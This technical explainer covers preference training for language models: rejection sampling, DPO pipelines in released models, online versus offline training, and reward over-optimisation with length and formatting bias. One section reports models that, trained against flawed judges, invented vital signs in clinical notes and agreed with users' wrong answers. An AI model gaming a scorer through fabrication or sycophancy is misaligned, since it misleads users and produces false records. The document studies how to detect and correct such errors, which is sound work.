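A correct final answer is good evidence of sound reasoning only if the answer is hard to guess. Suppose a model works out 40% of a set of four-option questions properly and guesses the rest. It gets about 55% right, and more than a quarter of those right answers are lucky guesses. Each lucky guess can enter the training data as a chosen answer with faulty reasoning. Pang, Yuan and colleagues point out this risk for ARC-Challenge and call their method robust to it because accuracy still rose. But the test also checks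 only the chosen option, so the gain does not show that the reasoning improved.

Similarly, a program can pass its tests despite containing a fault. In one scheduling problem, a candidate passed every test in the dataset although one of its functions returned too small a number for some inputs. For the 3-billion-parameter model, 1,397 of the 11,440 training programs passed as a whole but contained a function that failed its own tests.

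Rejected answers can contain correct steps, and DPO penalises those too. If a six-step solution goes wrong at step four, DPO lowers the probability of all six steps, including the three correct ones. To find the first wrong step, Hwang and colleagues had the model continue the solution four times from each step. They took the first step from which no continuation reached the right answer to be the mistake. They then built a new pair whose prompt included all the steps before the mistake. The rejected answer was the faulty step alone, and the chosen answer was a continuation that reached the right answer.

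With DPO on these pairs, DeepSeek-Math-7B reached 78.5% on GSM8K and 37.7% on MATH, compared with 74.8% and 34.9% for pairs of whole solutions. When the rejected text also included the steps after the mistake, the scores were 75.9% and 36.8%. Leaving those steps out may help because they are often sound reasoning from a wrong number. The test for a mistake can also flag a correct step, since all four continuations may fail because the rest of the problem is too hard for the model.

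*MARGE* (Gao, Lin and colleagues, 2025) builds preference pairs without having to find the mistake in a solution. The method takes one of the model's own solutions, continues it from every intermediate step, and pairs a correct continuation with an incorrect one from the same step. The shared opening becomes part of the prompt, so DPO compares only the continuations. The method starts from a correct solution for hard problems and an incorrect one for easy problems, which makes it more likely to produce both kinds of continuation.

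For code, the function tests locate faults well. When Nechnech and colleagues replaced the functions that had failed their own tests with reference versions, 74.9% of the failing programs passed. Replacing the same number of passing functions repaired only 1.2%. They trained the 3-billion-parameter model on both function-level and whole-program labels, using KTO, a relative of DPO that learns from single answers marked good or bad. The model solved an average of 12.8% of the hard BigCodeBench tasks over three runs, against 11.3% with whole-program labels alone. The gain on that benchmark disappeared when they ignored the faulty functions inside passing programs.

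## How do released models combine the two methods?

Developers combine rejection sampling and DPO in two ways. In a serial pipeline, best-of-N sampling supplies answers for supervised fine-tuning, and DPO then trains the model on pairs from another source. In a fused pipeline, such as RS-DPO, the scored samples themselves become the DPO pairs, so a biased scorer affects the choice of both preferred and rejected answers. In a serial pipeline, a biased scorer affects only which examples the model imitates, and the later pairs can correct its mistakes if their labels come from elsewhere.

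Lambert calls rejection sampling one of the most widely used and least documented methods in this kind of training. Many developers of leading models don't publish how they train them, so most of the detail comes from projects that release their models openly.

### Llama 3: best-of-N, then DPO

Llama 3, which Meta released in 2024, is the best-known model that applies the two methods in sequence. According to Meta's report *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, post-training ran in six rounds. In each round, the latest chat model typically wrote 10 to 30 answers per prompt, and a reward model picked the best one. Meta fine-tuned on these answers along with other data, then applied DPO to pairs of answers that annotators had compared, keeping only the pairs in which they found one answer clearly better.

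The two stages were not fully independent, because Meta also trained the reward model on human comparisons collected in this way. If the annotators shared a bias, it could reach the final model through both stages.

### Tülu 3 and Olmo 3: pairs from stronger and weaker models

Tülu 3, a 2024 model from the Allen Institute for AI, is closer to the fused type. Several models, including its own SFT model, answered each prompt. GPT-4o rated the answers, and the best-rated one became the chosen answer for DPO. The developers then added reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), online training on scores from automatic checks.

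The institute's later Olmo 3 family includes a "Think" version, which writes out its reasoning, and an "Instruct" version, which answers directly. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a recipe for Think that uses no scorer. Alibaba's 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote every chosen answer, and the 0.6-billion-parameter version wrote every rejected one. The developers filtered the chosen answers for unsuitable content but not the rejected ones, since mistakes in those may add useful contrast. They dropped Tülu 3's method for Think because it needs a varied pool of models, and few open models showed their reasoning.

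This rule treats the larger model's answer as better in every pair. On the developers' benchmarks, the larger Qwen model averaged 83.2% and the smaller one 35.1%. If their successes were independent, the rejected answer would be the only correct one in about 6% of pairs, and both answers would be correct in about 29%. The 6% figure is probably too high, because the two models tend to fail on the same hard problems. But when both answers are correct, DPO still trains the model towards whatever else distinguishes the larger model's writing.

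DPO on pairs of chosen and rejected answers raised the average score of a seven-billion-parameter Olmo model from 70.3% to 72.9%, while further fine-tuning on the chosen answers alone lowered it to 64.5%. DPO produced the largest gains in competition mathematics and programming, but accuracy on precise instructions, such as word limits, fell from 79.7% to 75.2%.

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) proposes that a model can learn from the difference in quality between two paired answers even when neither is good. In one test, the chosen answers came from a model that scored 11.4 points below the one being trained, but DPO raised the trained model's average by 2.1 points. With chosen answers from a slightly larger model, this recipe beat Tülu 3's preference data by 0.4 points.

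That seems to conflict with Pan and colleagues' finding that the quality of the chosen answer matters most. But their formula also implies that a small β amplifies the differences between the chosen and rejected answers, so the trained model can end up better than its examples. A small β can also amplify irrelevant differences, as may have happened when Huang and Goyal always chose one model's answers over another's. Both answers in Olmo 3's pairs came from the same model family, but from models of very different sizes, which may have made quality a larger part of the difference between the answers.

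For the Instruct version, Ettinger and colleagues added pairs chosen by a judge. Their first attempt used a newer judge, GPT-4.1, and a newer pool of models, but the results were no better than with the older data and sometimes worse. They suspected that nearly all the answers were now good, so the pairs contained little contrast. They then included answers from weaker models in every batch and always rejected the worst answer. They also limited the length difference to 100 tokens in the chat and multi-turn pairs, because both the judge and the larger model favoured long answers.

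Other developers have reused these pairs. AMD's *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes DPO on 150,000 of them, between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. At first, DPO made the model less accurate. Instella-MoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many sub-networks, and a load-balancing mechanism was spreading the tokens evenly among them. DPO changed the first-choice sub-network for 54% of tokens with this mechanism on, but only 5% with it off, and switching it off fixed the accuracy loss. The same recipe had caused no such loss in a model without sub-networks, so training on good pairs can still fail for reasons unrelated to how they were selected.

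### LLM-jp-4: scored samples become the pairs

*LLM-jp-4* (Liu, Kawahara and colleagues, 2026) describes a recipe that combines the two methods, and it states every selection rule. LLM-jp-4 is a Japanese family of two models, with 8 and 32 billion parameters. Each SFT model generated four answers per prompt, so each had its own training pairs. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b scored the answers for helpfulness from 1 to 10 or, on a separate set of prompts, for safety from 1 to 5.

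The selection rule was best-against-worst. If several answers tied for the lowest score, the developers could use two of them, giving two pairs. A pair then had to meet these conditions:

| | Helpfulness | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Top score | above 6 out of 10 | above 3 out of 5 |
| Score gap | at least 2 | at least 1 |
| Longer answer | at most 1.5 times the shorter | at most 1.5 times the shorter |

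Four answers with helpfulness scores of 8, 7, 7 and 5 yield a pair in which the 8 is chosen and the 5 is rejected. Scores of 6, 3, 2 and 1 yield no pair because the best answer scores too low. Scores of 9, 9, 8 and 8 also yield no pair, because the gap is too small. Unlike RS-DPO's threshold, the minimum top score stops a low-scoring answer from becoming the chosen one.

The length limit applies after the selection rule has picked the best and worst answers. In the sky example, best-against-worst picks A (310 words) over H (12 words). The limit discards that pair, so the prompt contributes nothing, although C and F are close in length and would have made a useful pair. Olmo 3's limit excludes different pairs. It would allow answers of 20 and 110 tokens, which LLM-jp-4's limit excludes, and reject answers of 600 and 850 tokens, which LLM-jp-4's limit allows.

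The rules left 154,561 pairs for the smaller model and 144,131 for the larger one. Fewer than 1% were safety pairs. DPO training ran for two passes over the data with β = 0.5, and no reinforcement learning followed.

gpt-oss-120b wrote most of the answers for supervised fine-tuning (SFT), filtered them for quality and then judged the DPO pairs, so any bias it has toward a certain style could enter the new models at three points. The developers used a different judge, GPT-5.4, for the final conversation tests, which makes those results more credible. The new models clearly beat the previous generation, but the developers changed the whole training process and report no scores for the SFT models alone, so the contribution of the DPO pairs is unknown.

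### What a fixed batch saves

In all these recipes, the developers generate the answers before DPO starts. Reinforcement learning keeps generating new answers during training, and for models that write long reasoning, this takes most of the time. In one typical Olmo 3 run, each step took 1,000 seconds, of which 125 were spent on training and the rest on waiting for answers.

For the 32-billion-parameter Think model, testing all the learning rates for DPO took about 18 hours with 64 graphics processors per job, so each job used at most about 1,150 processor-hours. The first reinforcement learning runs took about five days, and the developers later continued the best one for another 21 days on 224 processors, which used roughly 113,000 processor-hours. The DPO figure excludes the compute used to generate the pairs, but the developers generate them only once and can share them, as AMD's reuse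 shows.

### What a fixed batch loses

As the model improves, the old samples contain fewer of the mistakes it still makes. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, measured this effect by varying how often they replaced the model that generates the samples with the latest version. Offline DPO never replaces it, online DPO replaces it after every training step, and semi-online DPO replaces it every few steps.

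They compared these with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used online method. GRPO samples a group of answers and raises or lowers the probability of each according to how its reward compares with the group's average. If right answers earn a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0, and two of eight answers are right, the average is 0.25, so each right answer counts as +0.75 and each wrong one as −0.25.

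All runs started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For mathematics, a program checked the answers, and each DPO pair consisted of a random correct answer and a random wrong one. For chat, a reward model scored the answers, and each pair consisted of the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring ones. The table gives accuracy on Math500, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 with GPT-4 as judge, and the score on Arena-Hard, a set of demanding user requests, with GPT-4o as judge.

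| Method | Steps between updates | Math500 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 47.4 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | never updated | 53.7 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO | 100 | 58.9 | – | – |
| Semi-online DPO | 10 | 57.2 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO | 5 | – | 78.7 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 1 | 58.7 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 1 | 58.1 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

Offline DPO was clearly the weakest method, but fully online training was not necessary. In mathematics, updating every 100 steps worked as well as updating every step. In chat, updating every 100 steps made training unstable, but updating every five or ten gave most of the benefit. Developers can generate all the samples between updates in parallel, which keeps some of the efficiency of a fixed batch. DPO and GRPO were about equal overall, with DPO ahead on AlpacaEval and GRPO ahead on Arena-Hard.

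The size of the offline loss in chat may be specific to this set-up. The researchers used only 1,000 chat prompts and trained for up to 1,500 steps, with a full pass through the prompts every 32 steps. A long run on few prompts gives the model a lot of time to move away from its original samples. The reward model also gave long answers higher scores, so the researchers corrected for length when picking the best version of each model.

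In their other tests of DPO, pairing every right answer with every wrong one did not noticeably improve on a single random pair per prompt. Extra pairs from the same batch, the main advantage of RS-DPO, may therefore matter less when the samples are fresh. The likelihood term that helped Iterative RPO did not help here, and the chosen answers did not become much less likely without it.

Developers who have to keep a fixed batch can partly correct for its age. Song describes methods that weight each old answer according to how likely the current model is to write it, compared with the model that produced it, so answers that have become less likely count for less.

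### Does best-of-N fine-tuning need DPO at all?

If fresh samples matter most, a developer could resample often and skip the rejected answers. Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, tested this on mathematics with RAFT, the loop that fine-tunes on the best samples and then draws new ones. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, they report these average accuracies over three benchmarks:

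| Method | Average (%) |
|---|---|
| Before training | 23.6 |
| Iterative DPO | 48.8 |
| RAFT | 52.3 |
| PPO | 52.5 |
| RAFT++ | 56.1 |
| GRPO | 56.3 |

RAFT++ adds a correction for samples that go out of date within a round. It weights each token by its probability under the current model divided by its probability when sampled, and limits the effect of this ratio. Without the limit, the correction gave worse results than plain RAFT.

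RAFT++ learned faster than GRPO for about the first 100 rounds and then slowed down. Training only on right answers quickly made the model's answers less varied, so it found fewer new ways to solve problems. The wrong answers in GRPO seem to preserve some variety, but they don't always help. A simpler method that penalised wrong answers did better when prompts with only wrong answers were removed. GRPO ignores such prompts because every answer's score equals the group's average, and DPO with a right-or-wrong checker also skips them.

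The low score for iterative DPO conflicts with Lanchantin and colleagues' finding that DPO and GRPO nearly tied. Xiong and colleagues used the code of the DPO-R1 project, in which DPO also scored lower than PPO. Iterative DPO usually goes through a whole dataset before drawing new samples, while semi-online DPO drew new ones at least every 100 steps. This could explain the conflict, but the starting models also differed, and neither study isolated the cause.

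### Which stage do current pipelines leave to DPO?

In Tülu 3, Olmo 3 and Instella-MoE, DPO comes between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Olmo 3 provides the best evidence for this order. After 1,000 steps of RLVR, the seven-billion-parameter Think model averaged 71.9% when it started from the SFT model and 74.1% when it started from the DPO model. The DPO model averaged 72.7% before RLVR. These are single runs, so the smaller differences may be noise.

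The 32-billion-parameter Instruct model shows what each stage added:

| Benchmark | SFT | DPO | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 74.4 | 86.6 | 93.4 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 8.2 | 23.3 | 57.9 |
| BigBenchHard (reasoning) | 69.0 | 82.1 | 84.0 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 35.4 | 49.6 | 54.7 |
| IFBench (precise instructions) | 29.7 | 36.3 | 39.7 |
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 42.2 | 69.7 | 59.8 |

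DPO brought large gains on every benchmark in the table. RLVR helped most in competition mathematics, where a program can check the answer, but it lowered the win rate in chat. Instella-MoE's developers considered the DPO model already strong in mathematics and reasoning, so they used reinforcement learning only for following precise instructions.

The experiments by Lanchantin and colleagues give another reason to put checkable tasks last. Online DPO on chat prompts alone lowered Math500 accuracy from 47.4% to 35.0%. A model trained on mathematics first and chat second ended at 33.3%, losing all it had gained from the mathematics training. A model trained in the opposite order scored 54.7% and did better on chat than one trained on chat alone. Training on both at once gave 57.3% in mathematics, with a smaller gain in chat.

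Some developers leave out one of the stages. Ettinger and colleagues note that most recent projects to build reasoning models had skipped preference training. LLM-jp-4 stops after DPO, and its larger model solved only 30% of the AIME 2025 problems. Olmo 3's Instruct model scored 23.3% after DPO, and RLVR then more than doubled that.

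## How does selection turn a small scoring error into a steady bias?

All these pipelines depend on a scorer that sometimes ranks a worse answer above a better one. Random mistakes would largely cancel out over thousands of preference pairs, but mistakes that always favour the same feature do not. Selecting the pairs with the widest score gaps makes that feature an even more reliable predictor of which answer wins.

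### A model with one irrelevant feature

Suppose every candidate has a quality q and an amount f of some feature that users do not care about, such as extra length. Across candidates, q and f are independent, and each follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation (SD) of 1. The scorer mostly measures quality but gives some credit for the feature:

s = q + 0.5f

The variance of the scores is 1 + 0.25 = 1.25, so the feature accounts for a fifth of it. The score's correlation with the feature is 0.5/√1.25 = 0.447, and its correlation with quality is 1/√1.25 = 0.894.

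If the scorer compares two random candidates, the winner has more of the feature with probability 1/2 + arcsin(0.447)/π, or 65%. The same formula with 0.894 gives an 85% chance that the winner is the better answer. For a pair with a known score gap g, the probabilities are

P(winner has more of the feature) = Φ(0.4g/√1.6)

P(winner is better) = Φ(0.8g/√0.4)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. In each fraction, the numerator is the average difference between the two answers at that gap, and the denominator is the standard deviation of that difference. The last two rows of the table use the average gap for best-against-worst selection.

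| Pair | Average score gap | Winner has more of the feature | Winner is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two random candidates | 1.26 | 65% | 85% |
| Best and worst of 8 | 3.18 | 84% | over 99.9% |
| Best and worst of 64 | 5.24 | 95% | over 99.9% |

Choosing pairs with wide score gaps makes the quality labels much more accurate, but it also leaves fewer pairs in which the winner has less of the feature, and those are the pairs that could teach a model to ignore it. They make up 35% of random pairs, 16% of pairs at the average gap for eight samples and 5% at the average gap for 64. In the sky example, the threshold also removed the only two pairs in which the shorter answer won.

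A developer who checked the selected pairs by hand would probably miss the problem, because people would agree with nearly every label.

### When does the bias do real harm?

So far the bias does little harm. The optimal model for the penalised objective, π_opt, multiplies the SFT model's probabilities by exp(s/β), which raises average quality by 1/β and the average amount of the feature by half that, however small β is. For the same KL divergence, the model gains 89% of the quality that a perfect scorer would have given it. If users are indifferent to the feature, the missing 11% is the only loss.

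The result changes if users dislike too much or too little of the feature. Suppose an answer's true value to them is q − f², while the scorer still computes q + 0.5f. The table shows changes from the SFT model.

| β | KL divergence | Average score | Average quality | Average feature | Value to users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.625 | +1.25 | +1 | +0.5 | +0.75 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | +2.5 | +2 | +1 | +1 |
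| 0.25 | 10 | +5 | +4 | +2 | 0 |

The score keeps rising while the value to users peaks and then returns to where it started.

Rare but very large scoring errors can also do harm. Suppose a scorer measures quality perfectly except for a bug that adds between 10 and 1,000 points to one answer in a thousand. The best-scoring of eight candidates then has an average quality of 1.4, and the best-scoring of 100 has an average of 2.3. With 1,000 candidates the average drops to 1.2, because the pool contains a bugged answer 63% of the time and a bugged answer is then always selected. With 10,000 candidates the average is about zero. A checker that occasionally accepts a wrong answer creates a similar risk on problems that the model rarely solves.

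*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general version of this contrast for scoring errors that are independent of quality. If the errors have heavy tails, meaning that extreme values are far more common than under a bell curve, the average quality of the kept answers eventually falls back to its starting level as the score required to keep an answer rises. If the tails are light enough and quality has no upper limit, average quality rises without bound.

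Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models and found that their scores looked mostly light-tailed, although one test on random text was ambiguous. That makes the worst case less likely for such scorers. But Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that real errors are probably not independent of quality, so the reassuring half of the theorem may not apply either.

### How far does best-of-N move the answers?

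Researchers usually measure the strength of selection by the KL divergence between the selected answers and the model that produced them. For best-of-N the standard formula is

KL = log N − (N − 1)/N

which gives 1.2 for eight samples, 3.2 for 64 and 10.0 for 60,000. To derive it, give each answer a rank u between 0 and 1, equal to the share of the model's answers that score lower. Random answers have evenly spread ranks, while the best of N has the density N·u^(N−1). The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that density, log N + (N − 1)·E[log u], and E[log u] works out as −1/N.

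Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula, which many papers treat as exact, is only an upper bound. It is accurate when scores never tie and each answer is so improbable that the N samples are unlikely to contain repeats. If a model has only two possible answers and gives each half the time, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69, while the formula's value grows without limit as N increases.

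Ties lower the divergence when a program marks answers only as right or wrong. If a model solves a problem 10% of the time and ties break at random, best-of-64 has a divergence of about 2.3, not the 3.2 that the formula gives. The formula also describes only the selected answers, and a model trained on them with DPO and a small β can diverge much further.

### The over-optimisation curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurements of how selection against a flawed scorer affects true quality. They replaced human raters with a large "gold" reward model, which labelled comparisons to train smaller reward models. They then optimised against the small models with best-of-N or PPO and tracked the gold score. It rose at first and then fell, even as the small model's score continued to rise. With d as the square root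 of the KL divergence, the gold score followed these curves:

best-of-N: d(a − b·d)

PPO: d(a − b·log d)

The constants a and b depend on the reward model. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using data up to N = 1,000, then tested it successfully at N = 60,000. The value to users in the second table above follows the same formula, with a = 1.26 and b = 0.4, so a feature that helps the score but eventually annoys users is enough to produce such a curve. Gao and colleagues similarly attribute the decline in the gold score mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data, because independent bell-curve noise would leave the gold score rising.

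Larger reward models and more comparisons reduced the decline. Adding a KL penalty to PPO did not improve the gold score at the same divergence and had much the same effect as stopping training early.

These experiments did not include DPO, which has no separate reward model to exploit, but Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found similar curves for it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They trained models with one to seven billion parameters on existing summarisation pairs, using DPO and two related losses at seven values of β. GPT-4 judged the results. As the divergence grew, win rates rose and then fell, and the PPO formula fitted them well. Runs with a weak penalty often peaked after a quarter of one pass through the data. Neither the training loss nor the accuracy on preference pairs was a useful guide to the win rate, so a developer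 could not have used them to find the peak.

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) measured how much extra training data for the scorer helps. They used a 70-billion-parameter gold model to label up to 300,000 comparisons, trained smaller scorers on them, and selected the best of up to 8,192 answers. The highest gold score that selection could reach grew roughly with the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons. That square root increases by only 40% when M goes from 600 to 300,000. The trend held when simulated noise flipped a third of the labels, and when they replaced best-of-N with an approximation of π_opt.

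The theory puts the achievable gain at about √min(log M, KL), so a developer should allow more divergence only as the scorer's training data grows. But the gold model supplied every label, and the scorer's errors came from having too few labels or too little capacity. If the labels favour an irrelevant feature, training on more of them will make the scorer reproduce that preference more accurately.

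### What DPO learns from the selected pairs

The number of candidates also affects how strongly the pairs express a preference. Pukdee and colleagues derived the reward that best fits best-of-N pairs when the rejected answer is an independent draw from the base model. For answers that are individually rare, it is approximately

r(y) = (N − 1) · log F(y) + constant

where F(y) is the share of the base model's answers that score no higher than y. Take one answer at the 90th percentile and another at the 60th. With N = 2, the learned reward prefers the first with a probability of 60%. With N = 8 the probability is 94%, and with N = 64 it is practically 100%. Neither answer has changed, but the larger candidate pool has turned a mild preference into near certainty.

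The proof shows that if the selector never makes a mistake, the learned reward keeps the selector's ranking. By the same argument, a reward fitted to a biased scorer's choices will reproduce the biased ranking, and more strongly as N grows. The result concerns reward models, but it should also apply to DPO, for the same reason that the paper's point about missing comparisons does.

Their experiments also show when a large N is worthwhile. On the UltraFeedback prompts, 2,048 pairs with N = 16 gave the same accuracy as 8,192 pairs with N = 2, but required generating twice as many answers. In a synthetic test with 131,072 pairs, N = 2 beat N = 8 by up to ten points, because the larger N left too few comparisons between middling answers.

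DPO adds a further difficulty because its labels record which answer won but not why. At the average gap produced by pairing the best and worst of 64 candidates, a model could fit 95% of the pairs by learning only the irrelevant feature. If that feature is easier to learn than quality, the model may well learn it first. Rafailov and colleagues' experiments on DPO-type losses offer some support for this, since smaller models and models under a tighter KL constraint relied more on length, a very simple feature.

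Repeated rounds can compound the bias. In the worked model, the best of eight candidates has on average 0.64 SD more of the feature than a typical candidate. If each round of training raises the model's average by that amount without changing the spread, and the next round samples from the new model, then after three rounds the average answer has more of the feature than 97% of the original model's answers. A single round of best-of-N would need more than 50,000 candidates to move the average as far. If each round uses the latest model as its reference, as Iterative RPO does, the KL penalty limits how far the model moves in each round but not how far it ends up from the original model.

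New labels can slow this down. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) reports that over-optimisation shrank over successive rounds when developers retrained the reward model each round, although the gains levelled off after about three rounds. Restarting each round from the original model was the most robust option. The study used reinforcement learning with a simulated gold model. A DPO pipeline that samples new answers but keeps the same scorer does not correct the scorer's errors.

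### Finding the scorer's errors before training

Two recent methods spend a limited number of trusted labels on the answers where the scorer is most likely to be wrong. One looks for conflicts between the scorer and the base model. In *Targeting Misalignment*, Liu, Khajavi and colleagues (2025) computed a conflict score for each answer:

| (score − average score)/SD − (log-probability − average log-probability)/SD |

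The averages and standard deviations (SD) come from the answers sampled for the same prompt. An answer that scores 2 SD above average but has a log-probability 1 SD below average gets a conflict score of 3. A second measure compares how the scorer and the model rank all the answers. Prompts with strong disagreement on both measures go to a reviewer, whose labels are then used to improve the scorer.

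The researchers tested this with PPO, not DPO. Their original scorer was deliberately incomplete. Its safety training data, for example, covered eight of 19 categories of harm. Reward models or GPT-4o stood in for human reviewers. The table gives the average gold reward at the best conflict threshold, with labels from reward models.

| Method | Safety (lower is safer) | Helpfulness (higher is better) |
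|---|---|---|
| PPO with the original scorer | 3.92 | −2.32 |
| RSO | 2.84 | −1.02 |
| PPO after adding random labels | −0.64 | 1.03 |
| PPO after adding conflict labels | −2.90 | 3.36 |

Extra labels helped, but randomly chosen ones provided about two-thirds of the safety improvement and three-fifths of the helpfulness improvement. The random baseline is also unstable. A stricter threshold means fewer labels, yet moving from a threshold of 1.5 to 1.6 improved its safety result from 2.29 to −0.64. The conflict method's lead is smaller than that change, so much of it may be due to chance. The conflict method also misses biases that the scorer and the base model share, because they produce no conflict.

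*How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) introduced envelope sampling, a method for finding errors that are rare before training and common afterwards. In the scoring bug example, eight random answers from the original model would include a bugged one less than 1% of the time. A model optimised against the faulty scorer would produce such answers far more often. The method therefore draws answers from an optimised model and accepts improbable ones at a higher rate, so that the sample covers many kinds of error. Experts label this sample, developers use the labels to correct the scorer, and training starts again from the original model.

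In one of the tests, which used DPO, a four-billion-parameter model wrote clinical notes from conversations between doctors and patients, and a judge model scored them for completeness. The judge rewarded notes that listed vital signs, even invented ones. Another language model rewrote the judge's instructions after seeing eight labelled notes. The share of notes with at least three invented vital signs rose from 1.6% to 19.8% during DPO when those eight notes came from the original model, but fell to 1.0% when they came from envelope sampling.

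GPT-5.6, not physicians, provided the labels in this test. Its quality rating for the notes fell from 0.651 to 0.563 with ordinary sampling and rose to 0.658 with envelope sampling. Envelope sampling prevented the decline, but DPO still improved overall quality very little.

In a second test, a model answered trivia questions after a user had suggested a wrong answer, and the judge rewarded agreement with the user. Dandapanthula and colleagues calculated the optimal model directly instead of training one. Optimising against the uncorrected judge raised the error rate from 3.1% to 37.7%. Correcting the judge with 256 labels on ordinary samples left the error rate above 33%, but using 256 envelope samples instead lowered it to 2.1%.

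The theory behind the method assumes that the scorer is already fairly close to the true reward, which developers usually cannot verify. The method is also unnecessary for finding an error as common as the one in the worked model, where the scorer ranks the worse answer higher in 15% of random pairs. In every one of those pairs, the worse answer has more of the irrelevant feature, so developers could find the bias by getting trusted labels for a modest number of random pairs and checking what the scorer's mistakes have in common.

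## Why do selected answers grow longer, more formatted and more agreeable?

In the worked model, a scorer rewarded a feature that users do not care about. The best-documented features of this kind are length, formatting and agreement with the user. They are also easy to produce, because adding words, putting text in bold or endorsing the user's opinion requires no further knowledge of the subject.

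### How preference training lengthens answers

*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) attributes the early evidence on length to two papers. Singhal and colleagues (2023) linked reward models' scores to answer length and to wordier models after reinforcement learning, and Park and colleagues (2024) found that models were also wordier after DPO.

Recent measurements still show a preference for longer answers. *BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) used MultiPref, a public dataset of 30,847 judgements by 227 people, and found that when one answer had at least 1.5 times as many words as the other, the longer one won about 73% of the time. DPO on these pairs lengthened the average answer of a half-billion-parameter model from 289 to 385 tokens, and that of an eight-billion-parameter model from 310 to 378. The pairs already existed and were not made by matching the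 best answer with the worst, so that selection rule did not add to the preference for length.

The DPO loss can add to the effect. Its implicit reward sums the log-ratios of an answer's tokens, so the same change per token changes the reward more in a longer answer. If training has raised the log-probability of every token in the chosen answers by 0.01, a chosen answer of 100 tokens has a log-ratio of 1, and one of 400 tokens has a log-ratio of 4. Part of the implicit reward gap between two answers of different lengths therefore comes from length alone.

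### Correcting the loss for length

Length-normalised DPO replaces the sum with an average. *Limite 1B* (2026), a recent model report, gives the reward as

β · (1/|y|) · log[π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)]

where |y| is the number of tokens. In the example above, both answers now have an average of 0.01. Averages are much smaller than sums, so β has to be larger. The report uses β = 5, which is equivalent to an ordinary β of 0.1 for an answer of 50 tokens and 0.01 for one of 500. This removes the arithmetical advantage of long answers, but it leaves the labels as they were. If the longer answer wins in most pairs, the model can still learn to write more. The averaged loss also no longer follows exactly from the penalised objective, whose solution involves the log-probability of the whole answer.

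SimPO, which Meng, Xia and Chen introduced in 2024, also averages over tokens but drops the reference model:

loss = −log σ( β · log π(y⁺ | x)/|y⁺| − β · log π(y⁻ | x)/|y⁻| − γ )

The constant γ is the margin by which the chosen answer's score should exceed the rejected answer's. Leaving out the reference model saves memory, but the loss then has no term that keeps the model close to its starting point.

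SamPO keeps the sum but uses the same number of tokens from each answer. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) explains that the method randomly picks as many tokens from each answer as the shorter one contains, and adds up only those.

Park and colleagues' R-DPO adds α(|y⁺| − |y⁻|) to the implicit reward gap inside σ, which reduces the influence of pairs in which the longer answer won. With α = 0.005, a pair starts training with a weight of 0.27 instead of 0.50 if the chosen answer is 200 tokens longer than the rejected one, and 0.73 if it is 200 tokens shorter.

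BA-DPO makes a similar correction but learns its size from the data. It adds a parameter θ to the gap if only the chosen answer has a declared attribute, such as being long, and subtracts θ if only the rejected answer has it. On MultiPref, θ settled at about 0.8 for the smaller model. At the start of training, that value would give a pair a weight of 0.31 if the long answer won and 0.69 if the short answer won.

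Ferrara and colleagues compared several of these methods. Besides average length, they report how much more accurately each model's implicit reward predicted people's choices between answers of clearly different lengths than between answers of similar length. Much higher accuracy on the pairs with different lengths suggests that the model relies on length, and lower accuracy on those pairs suggests that it has learned to prefer short answers.

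| Method | Tokens, smaller model | Accuracy difference (points) | Tokens, larger model | Accuracy difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 289 | – | 310 | – |
| DPO | 385 | 12.6 | 378 | 9.5 |
| SamPO | 421 | 8.8 | 383 | 6.1 |
| R-DPO, α = 0.005 | 311 | −4.0 | 317 | −3.8 |
| BA-DPO, one shared θ | 341 | 1.9 | 344 | 3.4 |

SamPO's answers were even longer than DPO's, which suggests that the labels lengthened answers in this dataset more than the summing did. R-DPO kept answers short but overcorrected. BA-DPO removed about half of the added length. It is unclear whether the shorter answers were as good, because the reward model used to judge quality gave higher scores to methods with longer answers.

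### Limiting the length difference within pairs

Developers can also leave the loss unchanged and discard pairs of very unequal length. LLM-jp-4's limit, a ratio of 1.5, left the sky example without a pair under best-against-worst selection. The limit would also discard all ten pairs that pass the RS-DPO threshold, because even the closest in length, C over G, has 45 words against 25, a ratio of 1.8. In this example, the limit therefore removes the length bias only by dropping the prompt from the training data.

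Applying the limit before selecting by score gap gives a better outcome. Four of the original 28 pairs meet the limit: A over B, B over D, C over E and C over F. Of these, C over F has the widest gap, at 1.1. A developer who kept the pair with the widest remaining gap for each prompt, instead of requiring a gap of at least 1.73, would train on this useful pair.

### When a length penalty causes other problems

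Suppressing length can make formatting bias worse. In Ferrara and colleagues' study, the smaller model's answers fell sharply to 138 tokens under R-DPO at its published setting of α = 0.02. Yet 70% of them used Markdown formatting, such as headings, lists and bold text, compared with 62% under ordinary DPO.

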